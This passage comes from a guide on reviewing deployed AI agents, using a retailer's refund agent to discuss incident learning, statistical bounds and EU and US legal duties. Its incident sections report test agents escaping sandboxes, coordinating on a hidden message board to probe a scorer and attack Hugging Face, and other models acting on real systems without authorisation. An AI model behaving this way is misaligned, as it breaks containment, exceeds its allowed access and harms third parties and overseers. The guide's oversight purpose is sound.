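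Partners can also agree to tell each other about incidents. A fault that starts with the courier may cause harm only at the retailer, and unless the retailer reports it, other shops that use the same courier have to discover it themselves. Sharing doesn't have to expose customers. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

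None of these agreements binds the developer of an unknown shopping agent. For open environments, Reid and colleagues describe two designs. One is to give the agent a narrow job, few tools and strict limits, and to assume any counterparty may be hostile. The other is a more general agent that uses shared identity and reputation services to decide whom to trust. Those services are still largely immature, so the first design suits a refund agent much better.

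The retailer could still offer faster decisions to shopping agents that log in and accept its terms, which would encourage operators to identify their agents. Operators who want to hide their agents would keep using the ordinary form, so the form needs the same protections as before.

The last option is to withdraw the agent, and the managers should decide in advance what would justify this, for example if the refund agent pays more than a quarter of the invalid test claims from current shopping agents. In the comparison above it pays 30%, so under that rule the retailer would stop automatic refunds on the public form until a new test gives a better result. Employees would take over those claims, and the agent could continue to handle customers who log in. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation chooses to enter an open environment. It can usually choose to leave if it has kept enough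 staff to do the work.

### Can anyone review agents they cannot inspect?

A director might object that this procedure is guesswork. The retailer doesn't know which models the shopping agents run on, what their instructions are or when they will change, so any test result could be out of date before the managers read it.

Much of this was also true of human customers. The retailer never knew which of them were lying, so it asked for evidence, limited what one employee could pay out, and checked its losses. The managers are reviewing the retailer's own design, and they can work out some limits on harm without knowing anything about the customers' agents. As long as the $10,000 cap works, false claims can cost the retailer no more than that each day, whatever shopping agents send them. At that rate, losses would reach the $15,000 quarterly limit in a day and a half, so the retailer needs someone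 who can stop its agent by the next morning, including at weekends.

The comparison with human customers is limited because software can repeat a successful trick thousands of times before anyone notices. The managers should therefore rely more on limits they can enforce than on predictions of how counterparties will behave. For example, they can check a claim that the company can lose at most $10,000 a day. A claim that the agent handles shopping agents well is much weaker, and they should record it with the date and the counterparties tested.

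The objection is harder to answer when the harm falls on someone else. A cap on the retailer's losses wouldn't reveal a problem like the one at the German petrol stations, where the deployers profited at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues argue that detecting such patterns requires monitoring across many organisations. A marketplace operator could do this under federated governance, but in an open environment there may be nobody who can. A deployer can watch its own margins for an unexplained rise, and should record that it can't see what happens in other organisations.

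A daily limit doesn't protect against some losses. If the refund agent gives a customer's address to the wrong shopping agent, the retailer can't get it back. The managers should ask whether the refund agent needs access to such information at all. The agent can settle most claims about broken kettles with an order number and a photograph, so the simplest protection is to remove its access to addresses.

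## What should a review learn from incidents, and from their absence?

Suppose the customer service manager objects to removing the refund agent's access to addresses, because the agent has never sent one to the wrong person. To answer, the other managers need to know how much they can conclude from a clean record. They also need a way to learn from incidents, including those at other companies.

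### Turning an incident into a design question

Incident response usually ends when staff have found a cause and corrected it. Managers reviewing an agent should also ask which design assumption failed, whether that agent relies on it too, and what evidence would show that it doesn't.

Suppose the refund agent paid the 12 customers twice in May because the payment tool reported a failure when the refund had gone through, so the agent tried again. Engineers repaired the tool, but the design had assumed that any tool's report of a failure is true. The agent may rely on the same assumption when it books a courier. To find out, engineers can make each tool return a false failure in a test system and see whether the agent checks the real result before trying again.

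The assumption is useful if the managers state it broadly enough to apply to other tools but specifically enough that an employee could design a test for it. "The payment tool no longer has May's fault" is too narrow, and "software can be wrong" is too broad.

### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers and relied on closed environments to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped through a shared service that supplied them with software, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,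 reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Several assumptions failed together. OpenAI had designed the tests assuming that the agents could not communicate with each other or reach the internet. The tests also gave agents no good way to stop when a task was impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI already had monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running them on these tests.

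*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic told its models their test environments had no internet access. The environments did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided them, so the models didn't need to break out of anything. They gained entry to the real systems of three organisations, mostly while treating those systems as part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

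The third case involved a model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks and made available to a limited number of its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that those tests covered the ways the model could go wrong in long tasks. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, started monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before it restored limited access. This is a company's account of its own good conduct, but the order of the steps is worth copying. OpenAI's caution with this model clearly hadn't extended to all its other systems, because on 20 July, the day it published the report, it worked out that its other agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

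### When a repair leaves the assumption in place

OpenAI had an earlier chance to correct its assumptions. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the shared software service to fail. Over the next two days, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and withdrew the shared password from new work. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another route to the internet and a new way to leave each other messages.

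The staff had fixed the particular weakness, but the tests still depended on the assumption that agents could not escape through this service. Managers reviewing that assumption would have asked whether the tests needed the service, and what would contain the agents if it failed again.

Even a perfectly sealed environment wouldn't have prevented every incident of this kind. Anthropic describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so the failed assumption was that it would stay within its task. A deployer that responded to the July incidents only by checking its network settings would still be exposed to this kind of failure.

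Reviewers should also treat a published cause as provisional. OpenAI names the agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was less important. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would not stop agents from trying to learn how the scorer works. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's planned corrections were outside their scope, so the claims about how well those will work are OpenAI's own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to have much more access, including the ability to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search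 the training data.

### Does the refund agent rely on the same assumptions?

All three cases concern the retailer when stated as assumptions, but its managers could easily dismiss them because the retailer doesn't test cyberattacks.

| Assumption that failed | Where the refund agent may rely on it | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A test environment can't affect real systems | The weekly run of 300 old claims uses a copy of the payment tool | A $1 test payment to an account the retailer owns never reaches the bank |
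| Agents that run separately can't influence each other | Several copies of the agent write notes in the same order records | One copy leaves a harmless instruction in a test order, and another copy ignores it |
| An agent that can't finish a task will stop | Some claims match no order | Fifty such test claims all go to an employee, and the agent opens no unrelated records |
| Monitoring covers every copy of the agent | Engineers run extra copies for tests and trials | Every copy on the model supplier's bill has a matching monitoring log |
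| Approval tests cover long tasks | The tests use single claims, but some disputes last for weeks | The agent keeps to its limits in 30 long disputes replayed from start to finish |

Some of these checks take an hour. If the test copy has no connection to the bank, the managers can record that and move on. If nobody can produce the evidence, the managers should add the assumption to the register as untested.

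### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. OpenAI had several before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the outage in July, the leaders of the response still didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

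OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, about eight weeks after the late-May observation. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Employees had seen important parts of the problem, but nobody with the power to change the tests had put those parts together.

Reports of near misses should go to the managers who review the design, and should state what prevented the harm. Suppose a retailer's refund agent tries to pay $900 for a $90 kettle. If its $100 limit blocks the payment, the retailer has evidence that the limit works and that the agent can misread a price. If a finance employee happens to notice the payment and stops it, only luck prevented the loss, so the managers should treat the design as though the money had gone.

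The retailer also needs a rule for alerts that staff can't interpret. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, the on-call staff would have needed to show that the alert was false before letting the test continue. People can still dismiss a real alert too quickly. When Anthropic checked its training environments this year, it found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives. To catch such mistakes, a second person at the retailer could re-examine ten dismissed alerts a month.

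Reading near-miss reports is more useful than counting them. A rise from three reports a month to nine could mean that the agent has become worse or that staff have become more willing to report. Managers shouldn't reward a low count, because that could discourage reporting, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

### Other organisations' incidents

The best evidence that a review should study other organisations' incidents comes from Anthropic. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the following day it had found all three of its incidents, the earliest from April. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The records had existed for up to three months before anyone had a reason to search them.

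Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed, as OpenAI's agents had. A search for the technique OpenAI's agents used, exploiting an unknown software flaw, would probably have missed Anthropic's agents, because they had used a connection someone had left open.

Even so, the first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that this further analysis found nothing of comparable or greater severity. If the retailer has kept its logs, it can run a small version of this search whenever it reads about a relevant failure elsewhere.

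Public incident databases can help a deployer hear about such failures. For example, the OECD's incident monitor lists *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry's two-sentence, AI-generated summary covers the cause, the three organisations and the company's response. It doesn't mention how many runs Anthropic examined or that the organisations it reached hadn't noticed. Its dates begin in April, which leaves out the January incident. A reviewer could use the entry to find the case but would need Anthropic's own reports to work out what to test.

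Databases built from public reports have larger gaps. An incident appears only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and discloses it, and few companies publish their near misses. Laws that require companies to report incidents may help with disclosure, but not with incidents that nobody notices. A list of incidents also omits the runs in which nothing went wrong, so a reader can't calculate a failure rate from it. Reid and colleagues point out that researchers often have no agreed way to estimate how frequently even single agents fail. The managers can use a database to find things to check, but they can conclude very little from the absence of entries about refund agents.

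### What a clean record can prove

The customer service manager's objection is about the retailer's own record. Since the October review lowered the refund agent's limit to $100, the agent has been settling about 800 claims a week, or 10,400 a quarter. By mid-November it has settled roughly 3,000, and nobody knows of an address going to the wrong person.

Suppose each claim has the same probability *p* of causing such an incident, independently of the others. The probability of no incident in *n* claims is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

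(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 claims, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

If the true rate were above 0.1%, the retailer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more incidents by now. This bound isn't an estimate of the rate, which may be zero. But the clean record is also compatible with a rate of 0.1%, which at 10,400 claims a quarter would mean about ten customers' addresses going to strangers every three months.

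Ruling out rare incidents takes a long record. To lower the bound to one incident a year, the retailer would need about 125,000 claims without an incident, which would take three years at the current rate. If its supplier forces a model change about once a year, as in the case study of a commercial product mentioned earlier, the retailer will never build up that record with one model.

The calculation also assumes that the retailer notices every incident. If it notices only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). If it notices half, the bound is 3/(3,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%, which is about 21 incidents a quarter. The true share may be lower, because a customer whose address has gone to a stranger may never find out.

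The retailer can estimate *d* by planting 20 invented disclosures in the logs that its staff check. If they find 10, the best estimate is one half, but the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%. At the lower end of that interval, the bound rises to nearly 0.4%. Even that may be too low, because people tend to plant the kinds of mistake they already know how to find.

Anthropic's figures show that the rule of three can give too low an upper bound when detection is poor. Before 23 July, the company knew of no such incident in its 141,006 runs. The rule would have put the upper bound at about 0.002%, or three affected runs, but the search found six. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of its transcripts after each test, so most incidents would have gone unnoticed.

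### Which runs count

The rule applies only to independent runs. Four of Anthropic's six affected runs came from one exercise and hit the same organisation, so they are closer to one event than to four. In the more extreme Hugging Face case, OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately, but they shared their discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Agents linked like this tend to behave well or fail as a group. If the refund agent's 3,000 claims arrived in 30 batches, each handled entirely right or entirely wrong, the retailer has 30 observations, and the upper bound is about 10% of batches.

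The runs must also be comparable with the agent's current work. If only 200 of the 3,000 claims were about furniture, the bound for furniture is 3/200, or 1.5%.

Runs from before a material change may not count at all. If the supplier replaced the model after the first 2,400 claims, those claims are evidence about the old model. The new model has handled 600, which gives a bound of 0.5%, five times as high. Cuneo and colleagues use the label "not yet demonstrated" for a capability that exists but that nobody has evaluated. The label would fit the refund agent just after a model change.

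A new model, a new tool or a surge of shopping agents should probably reset the count of incident-free runs, but a change in the colour of the refund form needn't. The managers should make this decision separately for each kind of incident, and before they see the totals. Otherwise they'll be tempted to keep whichever old runs make the record look longest.

A past incident should stay on the agenda after a model change until someone shows that the new version handles the same situation safely. If the old model once disclosed an address, for example, changing the model doesn't prove that the cause is gone.

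### Responding to one vivid event

After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly argued in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two announcements in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

A single incident can disprove an assumption that something can't happen, but it provides almost no information about how often it happens. Managers therefore have good reason to check their own agent after one incident, but usually not enough reason to redesign it.

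Overreacting to an incident can do harm. If the retailer switched off its refund agent for a week after reading about the Hugging Face incident, employees would have to handle another 800 claims. The extra $1.50 per claim would total about $1,200, which the retailer could easily afford. But the shutdown would also double the number of claims employees read each day, from about 114 to 228, and tired approvers would probably let more bad claims through.

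Waiting for a second incident makes sense when the first did little harm and was reversible, such as a $20 refund sent twice, but much less sense when the harm is severe or permanent. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of internet access, before it had identified any of the three incidents. It later resumed them with new protections, which for outside testers include verifying before every test that the environment is closed. A temporary stop with conditions for restarting lets an organisation act on weak evidence without committing to an expensive redesign.

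One event can also make people too confident. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model continued after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, while the newest stopped. Anthropic hopes this reflects progress but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the breach, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different incident.

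The decision about addresses is fairly easy. The retailer has no evidence of a leak, but its record can't rule out ten leaks a quarter. Since the agent rarely needs an address, the managers should remove its access to them now. If the agent needed addresses for most of its work, the choice would be harder, and it would be worth paying for several thousand test claims before deciding.

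## When does a change in the law call for a change in design?

The managers had good reason to remove the refund agent's access to addresses even if no law required it. Without a legal duty, they could also have accepted the risk, as they accept up to $15,000 a quarter in invalid refunds, but they can't accept it if the law requires the change.

A change in the law calls for a change in design when the current design can't meet the new duty, or when nobody can show that it does. Many new laws require only a notice or an extra record. A design can also become unlawful without any change in the law, because the deployer has altered the agent or put it to a new use.

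### Three ways an agent's legal position can change

A legislature may introduce requirements that affect an agent that hasn't changed. Suppose a US state requires retailers to give written reasons within seven days for every refund they refuse. The refund agent already gives reasons within minutes, so its design can stay as it is. Claims waiting for an employee could miss the deadline, though, so the retailer might need another approver.

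A deployer may also bring an unchanged agent under an existing law by using it in a new market. In October, counsel found no new duty that affected the design, but at that time the retailer sold only in the US. If it opens an Irish website in December, it will take on duties under the EU AI Act, which covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the Act's current text.

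In the remaining case, a change to the agent itself invalidates a legal assessment it had already passed. The EU AI Act calls such a change a substantial modification.

Counsel follows new laws but may not hear about the Irish website unless the sales team mentions it, or about a new model unless the change approver does. The forms for approving new uses and design changes should therefore both include a question about whether counsel has seen the proposal.

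### Which EU duties apply to whom

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as education or employment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Annex III doesn't cover refunds for kettles, so the refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

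That could change if the retailer used the same agent, with the same model and tools, to decide which customers may pay in instalments. Annex III includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the agent would become high-risk. Scoring the same customers to detect financial fraud would not make it high-risk, because the entry on creditworthiness excludes that use. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials, so counsel should read the sales materials too.

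The Act also separates providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. The retailer put together the refund agent for its own use, so it is probably both provider and deployer. If it had bought a finished agent, the seller would normally be the provider. But under Article 25, a deployer that changes a purchased system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

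| Duty | Who has it | Which systems | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | High-risk | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Use, oversight and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | High-risk | The same two dates |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | High-risk | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, with notice from the deployer | High-risk | 2 August 2026, but see below |
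| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider | Any that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 |

It is unclear when providers must start complying with Articles 72 and 73. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the 2026 amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and these two articles are in Chapter IX. *Article 73* on the same site therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reports. However, the postponed sections include the rules that make a system high-risk, so a provider seems unlikely to owe a report on a high-risk system before those rules apply. A provider with a system in one of the listed areas should still get legal advice instead of relying on this interpretation.

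### When a design change restarts the assessment

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, records and human oversight. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A change counts as one if it meets both of these conditions:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment;
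- it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A new model is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. Suppose the provider of the instalment agent wrote in its first assessment that it would change models about once a year, and specified the tests each new model must pass. A switch that follows this plan should fall outside the definition. The same switch might be a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned it and the new model made more mistakes. Providers benefit from listing likely changes before the first assessment, because they can't plan them afterwards.

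The definition refers to "a change to an AI system", which leaves two gaps for a management review to cover. The definition doesn't clearly address a series of small changes, such as the five that together took the retailer over its loss limit. It also doesn't cover changes in the agent's environment. Shopping agents could make a credit agent's decisions much worse without anyone modifying the credit agent, and no new assessment would follow.

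### Duties that continue after approval

Providers could catch some of these changes through their continuing duties. *Article 9* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines risk management as a process that runs throughout the system's life and requires "regular systematic review and updating". The provider must identify risks from the intended use, evaluate those from foreseeable misuse, add any that appear in data from live use, and adopt measures against them. Foreseeable misuse explicitly includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Unlike the rules of some financial and safety regulators, Article 9 sets no interval for the review.

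Post-market monitoring provides the data from live use. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse evidence of a system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, to examine how it interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* extends this examination to other devices and software. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, so providers of Annex III systems may receive them only three months before their main duties begin.

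Deployers have different duties, and the European Commission's *Article 26* doesn't require them to review the design periodically. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An approver with less than three minutes for each decision may not have the necessary support, even if only the workload has changed. If a deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Suspending use is very difficult if the design can't be switched off or leaves no one to do the work once it is.

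Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for a good review. The retailer held its first review nine months after approval, and Anthropic found its January incident in August. With only six months of logs, the retailer couldn't have compared the autumn's decisions with those from the first weeks, and Anthropic might have had no logs of the incident. The managers should keep logs at least until the next review has finished, if data protection law allows it.

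### Serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count because the harm has to happen. The refund agent's 12 double payments wouldn't count either, since the agent isn't high-risk and the harm was small.

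The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and to two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

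The provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who rewrites the instructions to see whether the fault goes away could break this rule. A provider can prepare by designing the agent so that staff can easily disconnect it while saving its instructions, settings, memory and logs. Staff should practise this before they need to do it.

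Other laws still apply in the meantime. If the refund agent sent an Irish customer's address to a stranger, EU data protection law could require the retailer to notify the regulator within 72 hours, even though the agent isn't high-risk.

### Enacted, delayed and proposed rules

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the European Commission proposed changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the text on 16 June. The law firm CMS reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

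Suppose a company with a high-risk recruitment agent held a review in January 2026. The proposal was public, but the legal deadline was still 2 August. If the conformity assessment took four months, the company had to begin by 2 April, more than a month before the political agreement. A company that waited for the agreement would have avoided missing the deadline only because the negotiations succeeded.

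The managers should plan around the enacted date until another enacted text replaces it, but they can use a proposal to decide the order of the work. Better logs and training for the people who oversee the agent are worthwhile on either date, so that work comes first. An expensive outside assessment can wait until the last day the company could start it and still finish on time. If a proposal would add a duty rather than delay one, it is usually enough to assign someone to track the proposal and to avoid design choices that would be hard to reverse.

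The delayed duties are still law, so an agent that will still be running in December 2027 needs a plan for meeting them. CMS attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities, not to a decision that the duties were unnecessary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms that deployers of Annex III systems face the same date.

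Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) shows that the Omnibus also added duties. New bans apply from 2 December 2026 to certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. On the same day, a transparency duty under Article 50(2) begins for systems that generate text, images or sound and were on the market before 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. A manager who has read only that the EU delayed its AI law could miss both changes.

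Systems already in use get a further concession. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system in service before its start date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarifies who benefits. Systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless, by August 2030 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For other systems, the concession creates an incentive to leave an old design alone, even when a review has found that it needs improving. If managers postpone a safety improvement for this reason, they should record the reason so that an auditor can question it.

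### State laws in the US

The distinction between organisations that use AI and those that build the most powerful models is especially important in the US. As originally enacted in 2024, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 put duties on deployers of AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. It required them to assess each system's impact, check it for discrimination at least once a year, inform consumers, and offer an appeal against adverse decisions. These duties would probably apply to a decision on instalment credit but not to a kettle refund.

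In 2025, Colorado's legislators delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 so they could reconsider it. A summary of the 2024 version is therefore weak evidence of what a deployer must do now. Counsel should check the current statute before anyone changes a design to meet it. Until then, managers should record the duty as unconfirmed.

New York's RAISE Act targets large developers of frontier models and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 Mondaq article. Gardhouse and colleagues group it with a similar Californian law because both depend on characteristics of the developer, not the purpose of a particular system. They warn that this could miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. Illinois Senate Bill 315 also targets frontier developers. An Illinois bill receives a public act number once it becomes law, so the managers should ask for that number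 and the start date before they record SB 315 as enacted.

None of these developer laws would normally require the retailer to change its refund agent. They may still affect its model supplier, and anything the supplier has to publish about risks or incidents could be useful evidence for the assumption register.

### Tracing a duty to a design feature

The claim that an agent "complies with the EU AI Act" is as hard to check as the claim that it "is 98% accurate". The managers can make a legal claim testable by tracing each duty from the legal text to its interpretation, then to the behaviour it requires of the agent, the control that produces this behaviour, and the evidence that the control works.

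FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, points out that the EU AI Act's transparency duties already apply despite the delay for high-risk systems. Under Article 50(1), people who deal directly with an AI system must be able to learn that it is AI.

| Link | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|
| Legal text | A provider must design the system so that people it interacts with directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. |
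| Interpretation | The retailer is the provider. Its replies are signed "Refund Team", so the use of AI isn't obvious. Customers must have the information by their first interaction. |
| Agent behaviour | The customer sees a clear notice before or with the first reply, and the agent never claims to be a person. |
| Control | Ordinary software adds a fixed notice to the refund form and the first reply. The model can't remove or reword it. |
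| Evidence | An engineer checks the code, then sends 50 test claims through the website, email and phone app. All 50 produce the notice, and the record includes the date and version. |

Managers most often need help with interpreting the law. Official guidance is useful, but they should check whether it is final and which version of the law it covers. For example, the *Serious incident guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, turns Article 73 into practical measures but refers to the text of June 2024. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) was still a consultation on a draft.

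The choice of control affects how much evidence the retailer needs. If it only instructed the model to disclose that it is an AI, then by the rule of three, 300 successful tests would still be compatible with a 1% failure rate. A notice added by ordinary software is much easier to verify. For ideas about controls, the retailer could consult the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It sets out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege and interruptibility, and pairs each with technical practices and the governance context in places such as the EU, the US, China and Singapore. It describes practices for systems of several agents as less mature.

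Article 50(1) protects people, and a customer who uses a shopping agent may never see a notice that only the agent reads. Counsel could argue that such a customer isn't interacting directly with the refund agent, but it would be easier to avoid the argument by repeating the notice in the email that tells the customer the result.

The completed table also helps people assess later changes. If marketing wants to rename the agent "Aoife from Refunds", the change approver can see from it that customers would be even more likely to take the agent for a person. If the EU amends Article 50, counsel can see which controls to reconsider.

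### Do periodic reports show regulators how agents behave?

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act because a regulator could receive a complete set of documents like this and still know little about what an agent does every day. Much of the information the Act requires reaches authorities before a system goes on the market. Providers must update their risk assessments and technical documents, but they can generally do so through periodic reports, which may not contain what regulators need to monitor an agent.

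In the paper's opening example, Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop in its own offices, and the results improved substantially with better models and tools. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accurate report on the first shop could therefore have been a poor guide to the second.

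Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's risk categories depend too much on a system's intended use. If the retailer raised the refund agent's limit to $20,000, the agent could do much more damage, but Annex III still would not list refunds. They recommend giving regulators an ongoing view of how agents behave in practice, with more staff and technical expertise to support it.

There are also good reasons to keep periodic documents. Investigators can compare a dated description of the design with the present design, and a signature makes a particular person responsible for the description. Live access to logs would also expose customers' data, and people would have to read the logs. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. With so few people, regulators might learn more from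 a short report that directs them to the right 200 transcripts than from a constant supply of millions.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that regulators also receive incident reports, complaints and whistleblower disclosures, and can demand documents and data, inspect premises and, in some circumstances, see source code. Their criticism of periodic reports is based on legal analysis. They didn't compare regulators who relied on reports with regulators who had live access, so their criticism doesn't establish how much periodic reports miss. It is most convincing for agents whose tools, permissions or counterparties change between reports.

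The retailer can make its own documents more informative without waiting for the law to require it. Each periodic report could include the current permissions, every change since the last report, the results for claims that software wrote, and a random sample of complete cases. Internal audit would choose the sample, and personal details would be removed.

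## How often are automated systems reviewed in practice, and do the reviews find problems?

Article 9 of the EU AI Act lets providers choose the interval between reviews. The retailer also chose its own, reviewing the refund agent nine months after approval. The intervals that organisations state range from two weeks to five years, but they are hard to compare because they apply to different things, such as a sample of an agent's actions, a set of tests, a certificate or a whole design.

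### Reviews that start with a change

Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework for agents in May 2026. The framework recommends auditing agents "at regular intervals" but doesn't say how often. It does name four kinds of events that should start a review.

| Kind of trigger | IMDA's examples | An example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model updates, modified tools | The supplier replaces the model |
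| Environmental | A new domain, a changed business context | The shop starts selling furniture |
| Performance | Anomalous behaviour, worse results | The share of refunds wrongly paid rises from 1% to 1.8% |
| Regulatory | Changed compliance requirements | A state sets a deadline for explaining refusals |

The depth of the review depends on the risk. IMDA suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as a refined instruction, and a full governance review for material ones, such as a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

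Triggers work well for changes that happen on a particular day, but less well for gradual ones. Software's share of the retailer's claims rose to 9% over nine months, and no single week would have stood out. The lighter process could also let through a series of small changes like the five that took the retailer over its loss limit. The retailer could add its own rule that five minor changes since the last full review trigger another.

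Some organisations review an agent before they expand its use. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began giving coding agents to its own staff in October 2025. It kept the agents away from critical systems and didn't let them connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Before extending the agents to other public agencies, it fixed problems with its network settings and reduced the number of approvals users had to give. Reviewing before expansion is good timing for a growing deployment, but an agent that is never expanded would not get a review, even if everything around it changed.

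### Audits every two weeks at Dayos

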